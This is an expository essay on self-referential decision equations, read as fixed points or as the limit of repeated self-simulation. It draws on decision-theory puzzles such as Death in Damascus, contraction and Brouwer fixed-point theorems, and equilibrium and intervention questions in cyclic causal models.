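# Reading a self-referential decision equation as the limit of repeated self-simulation

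## The decision equation and its two readings

A decision equation is an equation with an agent's own output on both sides. It arises when the agent chooses by consulting a model of the world, and the modelled world contains that very choice. A forecaster whose published forecast changes the outcome faces such an equation. So does a player whose opponent is an exact copy, and so does anyone who has to deal with a reliable predictor. Write a for the output, and F(a) for the output the agent would choose if its model of itself gave a. The equation is then

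a = F(a).

An output that satisfies the decision equation is a fixed point of F, meaning F maps it to itself. At a fixed point, the agent's model of itself is correct.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, and compares the difficulty to drawing a map of a territory that includes the map. In ordinary models of choice, the agent stands outside its world, so this difficulty doesn't arise. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) drops that separation. Its agents make a single joint prediction of their perceptions and their own actions, so information about their own actions counts as evidence about other agents, and vice versa.

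The equation can be read in two ways. The fixed-point reading treats it as a condition, so any output that satisfies it is a candidate answer, however anyone found it. The limit reading treats it as shorthand for a procedure in which the agent simulates itself simulating itself, down to some starting guess, and the answer is the limit of the output as the nesting gets deeper. The two readings often agree, but they can differ on whether the equation has an answer at all and on what it would mean to intervene on the loop.

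The limit reading seems to have no founding text, but something close to it appeared in a dispute over whether social scientists can publish correct predictions. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *Reflexive Prediction*, recall the argument that this is impossible: the forecaster adjusts the forecast to allow for the public's reaction, the public reacts to the adjusted forecast, and so on without end. Each adjustment is one application of F. Grunberg and Modigliani answer with their own 1954 theorem, which replaces this endless procedure with a condition that some forecast might satisfy, namely that it remains true after the public reacts to it.

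### Nested simulation

To turn the procedure into mathematics, let s(n) be the agent's output when it runs n levels of simulation:

s(0) = guess, and s(n+1) = F(s(n)).

At depth three, the agent runs a simpler copy of itself, which runs a simpler copy, which runs a copy that does no simulating and returns the starting guess. The copy that receives the guess outputs F(guess), the copy above it outputs F(F(guess)), and the agent itself outputs F(F(F(guess))). The cutoff depth is the number of levels above the guess.

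Without a cutoff, the simulation never returns an output. *Embedded Agency* points out that if each of several agents tries to run the others' computation to see what they do, the result is an infinite loop. Game theory deals with this problem by going straight to equilibria, which are fixed points. Under the limit reading, we still simulate, but we run only finite simulations and check whether their outputs, s(1), s(2), s(3) and so on, settle. This requires an extra ingredient, the guess, which does not appear in a = F(a).

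### Two actions, four maps

With two actions, A and B, there are four possible maps F, because each of the two inputs can lead to either output.

| Map | F(A) | F(B) | Fixed points | Outputs from guess A | Outputs from guess B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant A | A | A | A | A, A, A, A… | B, A, A, A… |
| Constant B | B | B | B | A, B, B, B… | B, B, B, B… |
| Identity | A | B | A and B | A, A, A, A… | B, B, B, B… |
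| Swap | B | A | none | A, B, A, B… | B, A, B, A… |

The constants come up in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the usual story, the police hold two prisoners apart, and each can stay silent (cooperate) or inform on the other (defect). *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) uses the version in which the other player is the agent's psychological twin, with the same options and knowledge. Each player most prefers to defect while the other cooperates (a utility of 3, say), followed by mutual cooperation (2), mutual defection (1), and cooperating while the other defects (0).

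Suppose the agent's model of itself outputs "cooperate". The twin will then cooperate too, and if the agent treats the twin's move as settled, defecting yields 3 and cooperating yields 2. If the model outputs "defect", defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. So F maps both inputs to "defect", and after one level of simulation the result no longer depends on the initial guess. This is the reasoning of causal decision theory, which evaluates an act only by what it causes.

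Functional decision theory, which Soares and Levinstein defend, has the agent ask instead what would follow if its decision algorithm produced a given output wherever it runs. Both players then cooperate or both defect, and mutual cooperation has the higher payoff, 2 rather than 1. This comparison does not depend on what the agent expected itself to do, so F is again constant, this time at "cooperate". Both readings of the equation give a single, stable answer under either theory, but the two theories give opposite answers. F therefore depends on the agent's rule for evaluating acts as well as on the situation, and neither reading can settle a disagreement about that rule.

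An example of the identity is an agent who wants to go wherever the other agent goes. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (2015) has an example with two such agents and two restaurants, A and B. If the other diner is a copy, an agent whose self-model gives A expects the copy at A and goes to A, and the same holds for B, so both outputs are fixed points. Nested simulation doesn't help choose between them, because it returns the initial guess at every depth. This is true even if both diners think the food is much better at A, because an agent that starts from B expects its copy at B, and its best reply is still B.

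The forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points* gives a more everyday case. People who think they are competent work at improving and become competent, while people who think they are incompetent do not bother, so either belief comes true. The post proposes that the real decision is choosing the most effective fixed point. That may well be right, but it requires a ranking of the fixed points, which neither the equation nor the iteration contains. The restaurant paper also describes what it calls a Keynesian agent, with an operator that takes the whole map and returns its fixed points. This is a nearly pure form of the fixed-point reading.

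The swap has the best-known story, which entered decision theory with Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). The online notes *Death in Damascus* reproduce the passage and trace the tale to a 1934 play by Somerset Maugham, though it is no doubt older. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he is coming for him tomorrow. The man buys a camel and rides to Aleppo, where Death knocks on his door the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper make this a decision problem by adding that Death works from an appointment book, drawn up weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and that the man dies only if the book names the city he will be in.

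If the man's model of himself outputs Damascus, he expects Death in Damascus and prefers Aleppo. If it outputs Aleppo, he prefers Damascus. Neither output matches the choice it leads him to prefer, so on the fixed-point reading the equation has no solution. Nested simulation returns an output at every finite depth, but the output alternates between the two cities as the depth increases, so there is no limit. If the initial guess is Damascus, he stays at depths 0, 2 and 4 and flees at depths 1, 3 and 5. If the initial guess is Aleppo, the pattern is reversed.

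*Death in Damascus*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, in effect gives a depth-one answer. Someone who would normally put the chance of a sudden trip to Aleppo at 0.01% concludes, after Death's announcement, that Damascus is fatal with 99.99% probability, and flees. The entry describes this answer as prompt but based on a false calculation of expected utility. The same objection applies at any depth. The man at depth n responds to s(n−1) but actually chooses s(n), and in this problem the two always differ, so his model of himself is always wrong.

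With more than two actions, the sequence still either converges or cycles. If there are m actions, the m + 1 outputs s(0), s(1), up to s(m) must include a repeat. Suppose s(j) is the first output to equal an earlier one, s(i). Each output determines the next, so the sequence repeats from s(i) onward in a cycle of length j − i. Every guess therefore leads into a cycle within m steps, and the outputs converge exactly when that cycle has length one, that is, when it is a fixed point.

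With three actions, unlike with two, the equation can have a unique solution that nested simulation reaches only if it starts there. Suppose F swaps A and B and maps C to itself. The fixed-point reading gives a unique answer, C. Nested simulation finds C only if the initial guess is C, and from A or B it alternates between the two forever. The set of guesses that lead to a given fixed point or cycle is called its basin, so the basin of C contains only C.

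Of the m^m maps from a set of m actions to itself, m^(m−1) lead every guess to the same fixed point, by a standard count of rooted trees. That share, 1/m, is half of the maps for two actions (the two constant maps) and a tenth for ten. Real decision problems aren't drawn at random, so the share is a poor guide to how often this happens in practice. But it does mean that convergence from every guess requires some structure in F that brings it about.

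### Outputs that are probabilities

Often the output is a number and not a bare act: a published forecast, say, or the probability with which the agent will do something. Take a student who will sit down to a hard exercise with probability 0.2 if she is sure she won't, and 0.7 if she is sure she will, with the values in between on a straight line:

F(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p.

The equation p = 0.2 + 0.5p has one solution, 0.4. Nested simulation from the two extreme guesses runs as follows.

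| Depth | From guess 0 | From guess 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.4375 |
| 10 | 0.3996 | 0.4006 |

Each level halves the distance to 0.4. Starting from 1, that distance is 0.6, and after ten levels it is 0.6/1024, a little under 0.0006. After nine levels it would still be just above 0.001.

F is a contraction if, for some constant c below 1, any two outputs are at most c times as far apart as their inputs. In the student's case, c is 0.5. In his 1920 thesis, Banach proved the contraction theorem: a contraction on a complete space (one with no missing points for a sequence to converge to, such as a closed interval) has exactly one fixed point, and iteration from any starting point converges to it.

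Conrad, in *The Contraction Mapping Theorem*, gives a proof that also shows how deep one has to go. The first step moves the output by |s(1) − s(0)|. The next moves it by at most c times that, the one after by at most c² times that, and so on. The total distance still to travel after n levels is therefore at most the sum of a geometric series, which gives, for the fixed point a*,

|s(n) − a*| ≤ cⁿ/(1 − c) · |s(1) − s(0)|.

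For the student starting at 1, the right-hand side is 0.5ⁿ × 2 × 0.3, or 0.6 × 0.5ⁿ, which equals her actual error. The bound is exact for every straight-line map whose slope is at least 0 and below 1, so no better one holds in general, as Conrad notes. F cannot have two fixed points, because it would have to bring them closer together while leaving both where they are.

A second bound uses only the last two outputs:

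|s(n) − a*| ≤ c/(1 − c) · |s(n) − s(n−1)|.

The second bound is usually more useful because it takes account of how the simulation has gone. Conrad tries both bounds on the cosine function between 0 and 1, where c is about 0.84. Starting from 0, the first bound guarantees an error below 0.001 only at depth 51, while the second does so at depth 22. An agent that knows its own c can stop when two successive depths agree closely enough, but without a value for c, such agreement proves very little.

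When an agent's F is a contraction, the two readings coincide. There is one self-consistent output, and repeated simulation converges to it from any initial guess. After n rounds of simulation, the outputs of two agents that started with different guesses are at most cⁿ times as far apart as those guesses were.

In general, the constant has to stay below 1 by a definite margin. Conrad's example of why is F(x) = x + 1/x on the numbers from 1 upwards, which brings any two distinct points closer together but has no fixed point, because the outputs grow without limit under iteration. Probabilities lie in a closed, bounded interval, and Edelstein proved that on such an interval it is enough for F to bring any two distinct points strictly closer. Iteration then finds the unique fixed point, but without a guaranteed speed. For example, F(p) = p − p²/2 has 0 as its only fixed point. Starting from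 the guess 1, the outputs are 0.5, 0.375, 0.305 and so on, and it takes nearly 2,000 levels to get below 0.001, compared with ten for the student.

Contraction is, in a sense, the only reason for convergence. *A Converse to Banach's Fixed Point Theorem and its CLS Completeness* (Daskalakis, Tzamos and Zampetakis, 2017) proves that if F is continuous and iteration from every start converges to a unique fixed point, then under mild further conditions one can redefine distance so that F becomes a contraction. Because the theorem assumes convergence, it can't be used to determine whether a particular F converges.

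### The slope test

A simpler check works close to a fixed point. If F has a slope (a derivative) there, each level of simulation multiplies a small error by roughly that slope. The fixed point is attracting if the slope's absolute value is below 1, because nearby guesses move toward it, and repelling if the absolute value is above 1, because they move away. Successive outputs stay on one side of the fixed point when the slope is positive and alternate between sides when it is negative. The test is inconclusive when the slope is exactly 1 or −1. The slow map p − p²/2 has slope 1 at its fixed point and still attracts, whereas the identity has slope 1 everywhere and leaves every guess unchanged. Conrad's example f(x) = 1 − x, which is the swap applied to probabilities, has slope −1. Its fixed point is 0.5, but applying it twice returns any number to itself, so the guess 0.3 yields 0.7, 0.3,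 0.7 and so on forever.

The test is easiest to appreciate where there are several fixed points. Go back to the two restaurants, and suppose that the agent runs three independent copies of itself and goes where most of them go. If each copy picks A with probability p, the majority picks A with probability

F(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

The fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. The slope is 0 at both ends and 1.5 in the middle, so 0 and 1 attract nearby guesses and 0.5 repels them. From a guess of 0.49, the outputs fall, slowly at first, and after twelve levels the probability of A is 0.0008. From 0.51 it is 0.9992, so changing the guess by 0.02 changes which restaurant the agent almost certainly chooses. (An agent that ran three copies at every level would need 531,441 innermost copies to compute this.) All three fixed points satisfy the equation, and under the limit reading the guess determines which one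 the agent reaches. The forum post *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* similarly observes that when an AI system's predictions influence what it predicts, the fixed point it reaches depends on how it was initialised and on the details of the search.

Suppose the man in Damascus also runs three copies of himself and goes to the city that most of them avoid, so F(p) = 1 − 3p² + 2p³. This F is smooth and has exactly one fixed point, 0.5, where the slope is −1.5. Starting from a guess of 0.49, the outputs swing further and further to either side of 0.5 until they alternate between almost 0 and almost 1. The fixed-point reading gives a unique answer, but the limit reading gives none unless the guess is exactly 0.5 or the agent moves only part of the way toward F(p) at each level, a remedy called damping.

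### Brouwer's theorem

The smooth version of the problem always has a fixed point. By Brouwer's theorem, from around 1910, every continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself has one (a set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points). The proof is short for a single probability. F(0) is at least 0 and F(1) is at most 1, so F(p) − p is at or above zero when p = 0 and at or below zero when p = 1. Since it changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere.

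Grunberg and Modigliani used this theorem to answer the regress, and Herbert Simon did the same for election forecasts in the same year. If the public's reaction is a continuous function of the forecast and stays within the range of possible forecasts, then at least one forecast will come true after publication. The theorem proves that such a forecast exists but doesn't give a way to find it, and even endless adjustment may never reach it, as with the man and his three copies.

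For a single probability, bisection finds a fixed point without self-simulation. Each step evaluates F at the midpoint of the interval, checks whether the result is above or below the input, and keeps the half that must contain a fixed point. Ten evaluations narrow the answer to an interval shorter than 0.001, whatever the slope of F. The search needs many more evaluations in higher dimensions. *The Query Complexity of Local Search and Brouwer in Rounds* (2021) gives the number needed to find a point that F moves by no more than ε, when the searcher must submit the evaluations in a fixed number of batches. In two dimensions the number grows as (1/ε)² with one batch, (1/ε)^(4/3) with two and (1/ε)^(8/7) with three, and the exponent approaches 1 as batches are added. For a contraction with a given c, nested simulation needs only a number of levels proportional to log(1/ε), in any number of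 dimensions. Contraction therefore saves a great deal of computing time as well as strengthening Brouwer's guarantee.

Continuity is a restrictive assumption, because a maximising agent's choice tends to jump as its beliefs change. In Soares and Levinstein's version of the Damascus problem, survival is worth $1,000 and fleeing costs $1. If the man thinks he will stay with probability p, staying is worth 1000(1 − p) to him and fleeing is worth 1000p − 1. At p = 0.9, staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899, so he flees with certainty. The two are equal at p = 0.5005. Below that value F gives 1, and above it F gives 0. Brouwer's theorem does not apply because F is discontinuous there, and the graph jumps across the diagonal without touching it. A fixed point exists only if the man, when exactly indifferent, breaks the tie by staying with probability 0.5005.

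If F is continuous, every answer the limit reading gives is also an answer on the fixed-point reading, though not the other way round. Suppose that s(n) converges to L. Then s(n+1) also converges to L, since it is the same sequence one place further on. But s(n+1) is F(s(n)), which converges to F(L) because F is continuous at L. A sequence has only one limit, so L = F(L). Daskalakis and colleagues open their treatment of iteration with this argument.

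The argument fails where F has a jump. Let F(p) = p/2 for every p above 0, and F(0) = 1. This could describe an agent that does half as much as it expects to do, unless it expects to do nothing, in which case it does everything. Starting from the guess 1, the outputs are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, with limit 0. The guess 0 gives 1 at the first level and then the same sequence. Every guess leads to the same limit, which is about as good a result as the limit reading could give by the standards of the previous examples. But 0 is not a solution, because F(0) = 1, and there is no other solution, because no p above 0 equals its own half. An agent that adopted 0 as its decision and then consulted its model of itself once more would switch to 1.

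## Equilibrium equations and processes in time, 1960 to 2025

Econometricians disagreed about equations of this kind long before decision theorists did. In an economy, consumption depends on income, because households spend part of what they earn, and income depends on consumption, because one household's spending is another's earnings. A simultaneous equation model represents both dependencies in the same period, and its solution is a fixed point that satisfies both equations. Econometricians disputed whether the separate equations also describe causes, since each variable seems to come both before and after the other.

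Recursive models don't have this problem. Their equations have a triangular order, in which each variable depends only on variables higher up the list. In *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, Wold and Strotz (1960) tried to reconcile the two kinds of model by proposing that a causal chain running through time lies behind a simultaneous system. The system either approximates this chain or describes the state in which it comes to rest. In a companion paper, *Interdependence As a Specification Error*, Strotz (1960) examined what goes wrong when a modeller treats a short lag as no lag. As the lag shrinks to zero, the likelihood function, which statisticians maximise to estimate the coefficients, approaches a limit that differs from the likelihood function of the model without a lag.

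Basmann (1963), in *The Causal Interpretation of Non-Triangular Systems of Economic Relations*, objected to the claim, which he attributed to Wold and Strotz, that only triangular systems can be recursive and causal. As a counterexample, he gave a non-triangular model with correlated random disturbances that he argued was still causal and recursive. The debate continues in Dogra's (2024) *Paradoxes and Problems in the Causal Interpretation of Equilibrium Economics*, which argues that equilibrium models describe no process by which one of their variables affects another, so splitting the effect of a shock into "direct" and "indirect" parts can mislead.

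### Simultaneity as a limit

If a simultaneous model stands in for a process with very short lags, the process had better lead to the model's solution. Fisher (1967), in *A Correspondence Principle for Simultaneous Equation Models*, worked out when it does, and Fisher (1970) is the published version. He starts from the fact that economic statistics are mostly averages over a period, while people react much faster than that. Divide the period into n short steps, and let the variables at each step react to their values one step earlier:

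y(k) = A·y(k−1) + b.

Here y lists all the variables, the matrix A holds the coefficients with which they affect one another, and b holds everything that comes from outside the model. The average over the period, ȳ, then satisfies

ȳ = A·ȳ + b + A·(y(0) − y(n))/n.

The last term is there because the values that react, y(1) to y(n), and the values they react to, y(0) to y(n−1), differ only at the two ends. If it vanishes as n grows, the averages obey the simultaneous equations. This happens from every starting point exactly when each eigenvalue of A has an absolute value of at most 1 and none is equal to 1. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which A multiplies a particular pattern of deviations. It does the job of the slope when there are several variables.)

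Fisher's condition allows an eigenvalue of −1, as in the swap. When the swap is applied repeatedly to probabilities, its outputs alternate forever, but their average tends to the fixed point, 0.5. So Fisher's condition is a weaker form of the limit reading that requires only the average of the outputs to converge.

For nonlinear models, he directly requires that the averages converge to the solution from every starting point. The man in Damascus who goes to the city that most of his three copies avoid passes this test, because his outputs eventually alternate between almost 0 and almost 1 and so average 0.5. Soares and Levinstein's version of the problem, where F jumps, fails the test because the outputs also average 0.5 but the man is indifferent at 0.5005. If fleeing cost $500 instead of $1, he would be indifferent at 0.75 and the average would still be 0.5.

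Fisher also shows that damping solves any linear model that passes, as long as the fraction of the way each step moves is strictly between 0 and 1. For the swap, moving halfway reaches 0.5 in one step. He expected something similar for nonlinear models but could not prove it.

His most demanding condition concerns parts of a model. Economists often ask what would happen if the government controlled some variable directly, and they answer by dropping that variable's equation and solving the others. Fisher points out that the remaining equations must then pass the test by themselves, and this does not follow from the full model's passing. For example, let

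x(k) = 1.5x(k−1) − y(k−1) and y(k) = x(k−1) − 0.5y(k−1).

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, so the system settles at (0, 0) from any starting point. Now suppose someone holds y at 1. The remaining equation, x = 1.5x − 1, has the solution x = 2, but x goes from 0 to −1, −2.5, −4.75 and keeps falling without limit, because y no longer responds to changes in x.

With M equations there are up to 2^M − 1 such submodels, though many pass trivially. Fisher tested a 23-equation version of the Klein-Goldberger model of the American economy and about 140 of its submodels. The full model converged, but 34 submodels did not. All 34 contained the equations for hours worked and for the number of wage and salary workers, which made him suspicious of those two equations, though about 50 submodels containing both did converge.

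### Holding a variable or setting it once

Causal modellers now call this kind of outside control an intervention. In a structural causal model, each variable has one structural equation, with that variable on the left and its direct causes on the right. Each equation describes a separate mechanism, which someone could in principle change without changing the others. Judea Pearl's do-operator expresses the simplest such change. For example, do(x = 4) replaces the equation for x with x = 4 and leaves the other equations as they were.

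Take a loop of two variables:

x = 1 + 0.5y

y = 1 + 0.5x

The only solution is (2, 2). Under do(x = 4), the second equation gives y = 3. This is the equilibrium reading of an intervention, which replaces one equation with a constant and solves the rest. The dynamic reading treats the equations as rules for updating each variable from the last value of the other. An intervention then changes the process, which continues from the state it was in.

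On the dynamic reading, "setting x to 4" can mean two things. A sustained intervention holds x at 4 at every step, whereas a one-off intervention sets x to 4 once and then lets the process run. When the process starts from rest, the two interventions have the following effects.

| Step | x, sustained | y, sustained | x, one-off | y, one-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
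| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.125 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2.0625 |

The sustained intervention reaches the do-operator's answer after one step. After the one-off intervention, the system drifts back to (2, 2). The do-operator cannot represent a one-off change, because such a change leaves every equation as it was.

If both coefficients change from 0.5 to 2, the equations x = 1 + 2y and y = 1 + 2x still have exactly one solution, (−1, −1), but each step doubles the distance from it. From (−1.01, −1.01), both variables reach −11.24 after ten steps. Solving the equations can also give the wrong direction of change. If the constant in both equations rises from 1 to 2, the solution falls from −1 to −2, but a system that was resting at −1 moves up to 0, then 2, then 6. Fisher took his title from Paul Samuelson's correspondence principle, which uses the stability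 of the underlying process to restrict the static equations. The do-operator still works in this system because it cuts the loop. If x is held at 4, y goes to 9 and stays there.

Rewriting the same two equations as y = (x − 1)/2 and x = (y − 1)/2 makes the loop converge. The new equations are algebraically equivalent to the originals, but as update rules they lead to (−1, −1) from any starting point. Fisher answers that the modeller isn't free to do this, because each equation describes people who set a particular variable in response to other variables, as households set consumption, and the variable they set belongs on the left. He admits that the right choice is sometimes unclear, for instance whether a demand equation determines the quantity or the price.

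Where there are several resting points, a one-off intervention can have a permanent effect. Consider

z(n+1) = tanh(2z(n)),

where tanh is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. The fixed points are 0 and roughly ±0.957, and by the slope test the outer two attract and 0 repels. Suppose the system is resting at −0.957 and someone sets z to 0.1, once. The following values are 0.197, 0.375, 0.636, 0.854, 0.936 and 0.954, and z then settles near 0.957, where it stays with nobody holding it. If the same person had set z to −0.1, it would have gone back to −0.957. The equation has the same three solutions before and after the push, so solving it is no help in predicting which one the system will reach.

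### When intervening and settling do not commute

In these examples the process was known, so it was clear which equation belonged to which variable. Someone who has only the equilibrium equations must work this out, and can get it wrong.

Imagine a bathtub with the plug out and the tap running at 10 litres a minute. Water drains at 0.5 litres a minute for each centimetre of depth, so the level settles at 20 centimetres. At rest, two equations hold:

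outflow = inflow = 10

outflow = 0.5 × depth

Herbert Simon's causal ordering is a method for finding causal structure in a set of equations. One solves the smallest subset that can be solved separately, treats its variables as coming first, substitutes their values into the remaining equations, and repeats. Iwasaki and Simon applied the method to dynamic systems in 1994. Here, the first equation gives the outflow and the second then gives the depth, so the ordering runs from inflow to outflow to depth. If someone keeps the water at 30 centimetres with an extra hose, the outflow is 15, because deeper water drains faster. The ordering wrongly implies that the outflow would remain at 10, because it gives depth no effect on outflow.

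So intervening before the tub settles gives a different answer from letting it settle, deriving the ordering and then intervening. In 2005, Dash called this a violation of equilibration-manipulation commutability. The equilibrium equations of such a model can be accurate as long as nobody intervenes, and still mislead anyone who uses them to plan an intervention.

Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, avoid the problem by keeping track of where each equation came from. They begin with an equation for each variable's rate of change. For the loop above, these could be

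dx/dt = 1 + 0.5y − x

dy/dt = 1 + 0.5x − y.

Both rates are zero at rest, so Mooij and colleagues set them to zero, label each resulting equation with the variable whose rate it described, and solve it for that variable. Here this gives back the original loop. An intervention on x replaces the equation labelled x. The intervention is sustained, and they picture it as a controller that pushes x towards its target from time zero onwards, in the limit of infinite strength.

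The labels clear up the confusion about the bathtub. The equation "outflow = inflow" is labelled "depth" because it is the condition for the depth to stop changing. Holding the depth at 30 centimetres removes that equation, and the other equation then gives an outflow of 15.

Mooij and colleagues then prove that the order of the two operations doesn't matter, under two stability conditions. First, to derive a variable's structural equation, the variable must settle at the same value from every start when its causes are held fixed. Second, for the model to give the right answer under an intervention, the whole system must settle at a single state from every start while that intervention is in force. In continuous time, the loop with coefficients of 2 meets the condition on single variables. It also meets the condition on the whole system when someone holds x, which is why do(x = 4) gave the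 right answer, but not when no one intervenes. The bathtub does not meet the condition on single variables, because the water keeps rising if someone fixes the outflow at 8 litres a minute. So the labels are useful beyond the cases the theorem covers.

A row of weights connected by springs satisfies the conditions if there is friction. The Lotka-Volterra model of rabbits and wolves does not, because its populations cycle forever around one resting point and it has another at zero. Mooij and colleagues also consider holding the number of wolves constant. The rabbits then grow at a rate proportional to their number times (θ₁₁ − θ₁₂ × wolves), where the two θs are positive constants. The paper gives extinction of the rabbits as the stable outcome unless the number of wolves makes this bracket exactly zero. That can't be right when there are fewer wolves than that, because the bracket is then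 positive and the rabbits multiply without limit.

Moving to continuous time can change whether nested simulation converges. The man with three copies has a repelling fixed point at 0.5, because each level of simulation overshoots it. If he adjusts his self-model gradually, so that dp/dt = F(p) − p, p rises when it is below 0.5 and falls when it is above, so it converges to 0.5 from any start. This amounts to damping with infinitely small steps. Two processes can therefore share a structural equation even though only one of them converges to its solution. Mooij and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that different dynamics can yield identical structural models.

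Bongers, Blom and Mooij (2018), in *Causal Modeling of Dynamical Systems*, extend the construction to systems with random starting points and with equations that hold at every moment, such as the bathtub's "outflow = 0.5 × depth". They also no longer require a single resting state. Under certain convergence assumptions, intervening and settling still commute, and they present this as a different perspective on the violation that Dash described. The structural model's solutions then include the resting states of the process, of which there may be several. For example, a particle slowed by friction can come to rest anywhere, depending on its starting position and speed.

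### The order of updating

If a process moves in steps, the outcome also depends on which variable moves first. Suppose two diners, one at restaurant A and one at restaurant B, each want to be where the other is. If the diner at A reacts first, both end up at B, and if the diner at B reacts first, both end up at A. If they react at the same moment, they keep changing places forever. The equations, x = y and y = x, are the same in all three cases.

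Poole and Crowley's *Cyclic Causal Models with Discrete Variables* (2013) shows how large this effect can be when reactions involve chance. In its example, A and B are true-or-false variables. B takes the same value as A with probability 0.9, and A takes the opposite value from B with probability 0.9. A third variable, C, is true with probability 0.9 if A and B match and 0.1 if they don't.

Suppose that A updates first in each round, then B, then C. B is updated using the current value of A, so they match 90% of the time, and C is true with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If B updates before A, then A is updated using the current value of B, so they match only 10% of the time and the probability of C falls to 0.18. The causal relationships between individual variables are the same in both cases, and A and B each have a probability of 0.5 in either order.

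Solving the equations directly doesn't avoid this. Structural equations usually represent chance with independent hidden switches, each of which settles in advance how a variable will respond to a given input. In this example, with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, the switches make B copy A and A reverse B, and the equations have no solution, as in the swap. Poole and Crowley prove that independent switches always lead to such contradictions in a two-variable loop of this kind, as long as no probability is exactly 0 or 1.

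They instead take the model to represent the long-run distribution of the process, which they describe as a belief state that "will not be changed by more thinking". This resembles the limit reading, but more thinking leaves the distribution unchanged only if it follows the same update order. When no probability is 0 or 1, the long-run distribution does not depend on the starting state, so the result depends on the update order rather than on the guess, as it did in the previous section.

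The order matters more in some cases than in others. For a single loop, Poole and Crowley derive a limit on the difference the order can make. In the example, the limit is 0.8 and the actual difference is 0.64. They also tested a network of 12 locations that influence their neighbours. Four of the locations occupy equivalent positions, so by symmetry they should have the same probability, but they did in only 29.2% of the random orders. A modeller who picks an arbitrary order may therefore find differences between these locations that are caused only by the order. This problem arises once several outputs depend on one another, but not in nested simulation of a single output, because there each level has to wait for the one below.

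### Where the process started

In *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2019), Blom, Bongers and Mooij study a chemical reaction whose equilibrium depends on its initial conditions. A raw material, the substrate, flows in at a constant rate and binds to an enzyme to form a complex. The complex either splits back into substrate and enzyme or releases a product and frees the enzyme. The reaction does not use up the enzyme, so the total amount of free and bound enzyme stays constant.

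With the reaction rates that Blom and colleagues use in their simulation, their formulas give these resting concentrations for two different totals:

| Total enzyme at the start | Complex | Free enzyme | Substrate | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.364 | 0.636 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.364 | 1.636 | 0.311 | 0.800 |

Both rows satisfy the structural equations that Mooij and colleagues' method would give, because none of those equations includes the total. Blom and colleagues prove that no structural causal model of the four concentrations can distinguish the rows. If someone holds any three concentrations fixed, the value at which the fourth settles completely determines its structural equation. This gives the same four equations that both rows satisfy, and the total cannot be added to any of them.

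Interventions can create or remove this dependence on the starting conditions. If the free enzyme is held at a given level, the substrate always settles at the same value. If the substrate is held at 0.8, the complex settles at 0.364 when the total is 1 and at 0.727 when the total is 2. If the complex is held at any value other than 0.364, the system never settles.

Blom and colleagues consider only sustained interventions, but their formulas also imply the effects of one-off interventions. A single addition of substrate has no lasting effect on any of the concentrations, because the resting state doesn't depend on the initial amount of substrate. This is the behaviour of a contraction, whose limit doesn't depend on the starting guess. A single addition of enzyme permanently changes the substrate level, because the system preserves the total amount of enzyme, as the identity map preserves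 the starting guess. The system therefore contains both kinds of behaviour from the previous section.

Blom and colleagues propose representing such systems with causal constraints models, in which each equation comes with a list of the interventions under which it still holds. The enzyme total stays constant unless someone intervenes on the free enzyme or the complex, and supply equals demand unless someone fixes the price. Writing the starting conditions into the model solves the problem they posed. But in their paper on dynamical systems, the same three researchers (Bongers and colleagues) remark that the framework seems too flexible in general, and they keep structural models that can have several solutions.

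### Changing a mechanism without removing it

The do-operator cuts a variable off from its causes, but many policies only change how the variable responds to them. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (Saha, Rathore and Garain, 2025) studies interventions that replace a mechanism f with a·f + b, where a changes how strongly the variable depends on its causes and b adds a constant. The do-operator is the special case in which a is 0.

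Their main condition is that the system's equations together form a contraction with some constant κ below 1. They prove that every subset of the variables then has a unique solution, whatever values the others take. This covers all of Fisher's submodels, since a contraction remains one when some of the variables are held fixed. If, in addition, no scale factor a exceeds 1 in absolute value, the system is still a contraction after the intervention, and any sequence of such interventions is equivalent to a single one.

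Their example is a loop between consumption, C, and income, I. Without the random shocks, C = 0.5I + 1 and I = 0.4C + 0.5, which gives C = 1.5625 and I = 1.125. A reform reduces income's response by a fifth and adds a fixed supplement of 1, so that I = 0.8 × (0.4C + 0.5) + 1. Consumption rises to 2.024 and income to 2.048. By itself, the cut in income's response would lower income by 0.27, since it applies to the constant 0.5 as well as to the effect of consumption. The supplement adds 1.19 rather than 1 because the loop amplifies it, so the net rise in income is 0.92.

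Saha and colleagues can also answer questions about individual households. They infer a household's shocks from its observed consumption and income, then solve the reformed equations with the same shocks. Contraction guarantees exactly one answer. The method assumes that the household was in equilibrium when observed. If it was still adjusting, part of what looks like a shock would really be a shrinking deviation from equilibrium.

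For scale factors above 1, the proof still works as long as the largest factor times κ stays below 1. In the loop x = 1 + 0.5y and y = 1 + 0.5x, κ is 0.5, so any factor below 2 is safe. Beyond that, the theorem gives no verdict, and different things can happen:

- Multiplying the mechanism for x by 3 gives x = 3 + 1.5y. Combined with the equation for y, this still has a unique solution, (18, 10), and the process converges to it from any start.
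- Multiplying it by 4 gives x = 4 + 2y. Substituting y = 1 + 0.5x turns this into x = 6 + x, which has no solution.

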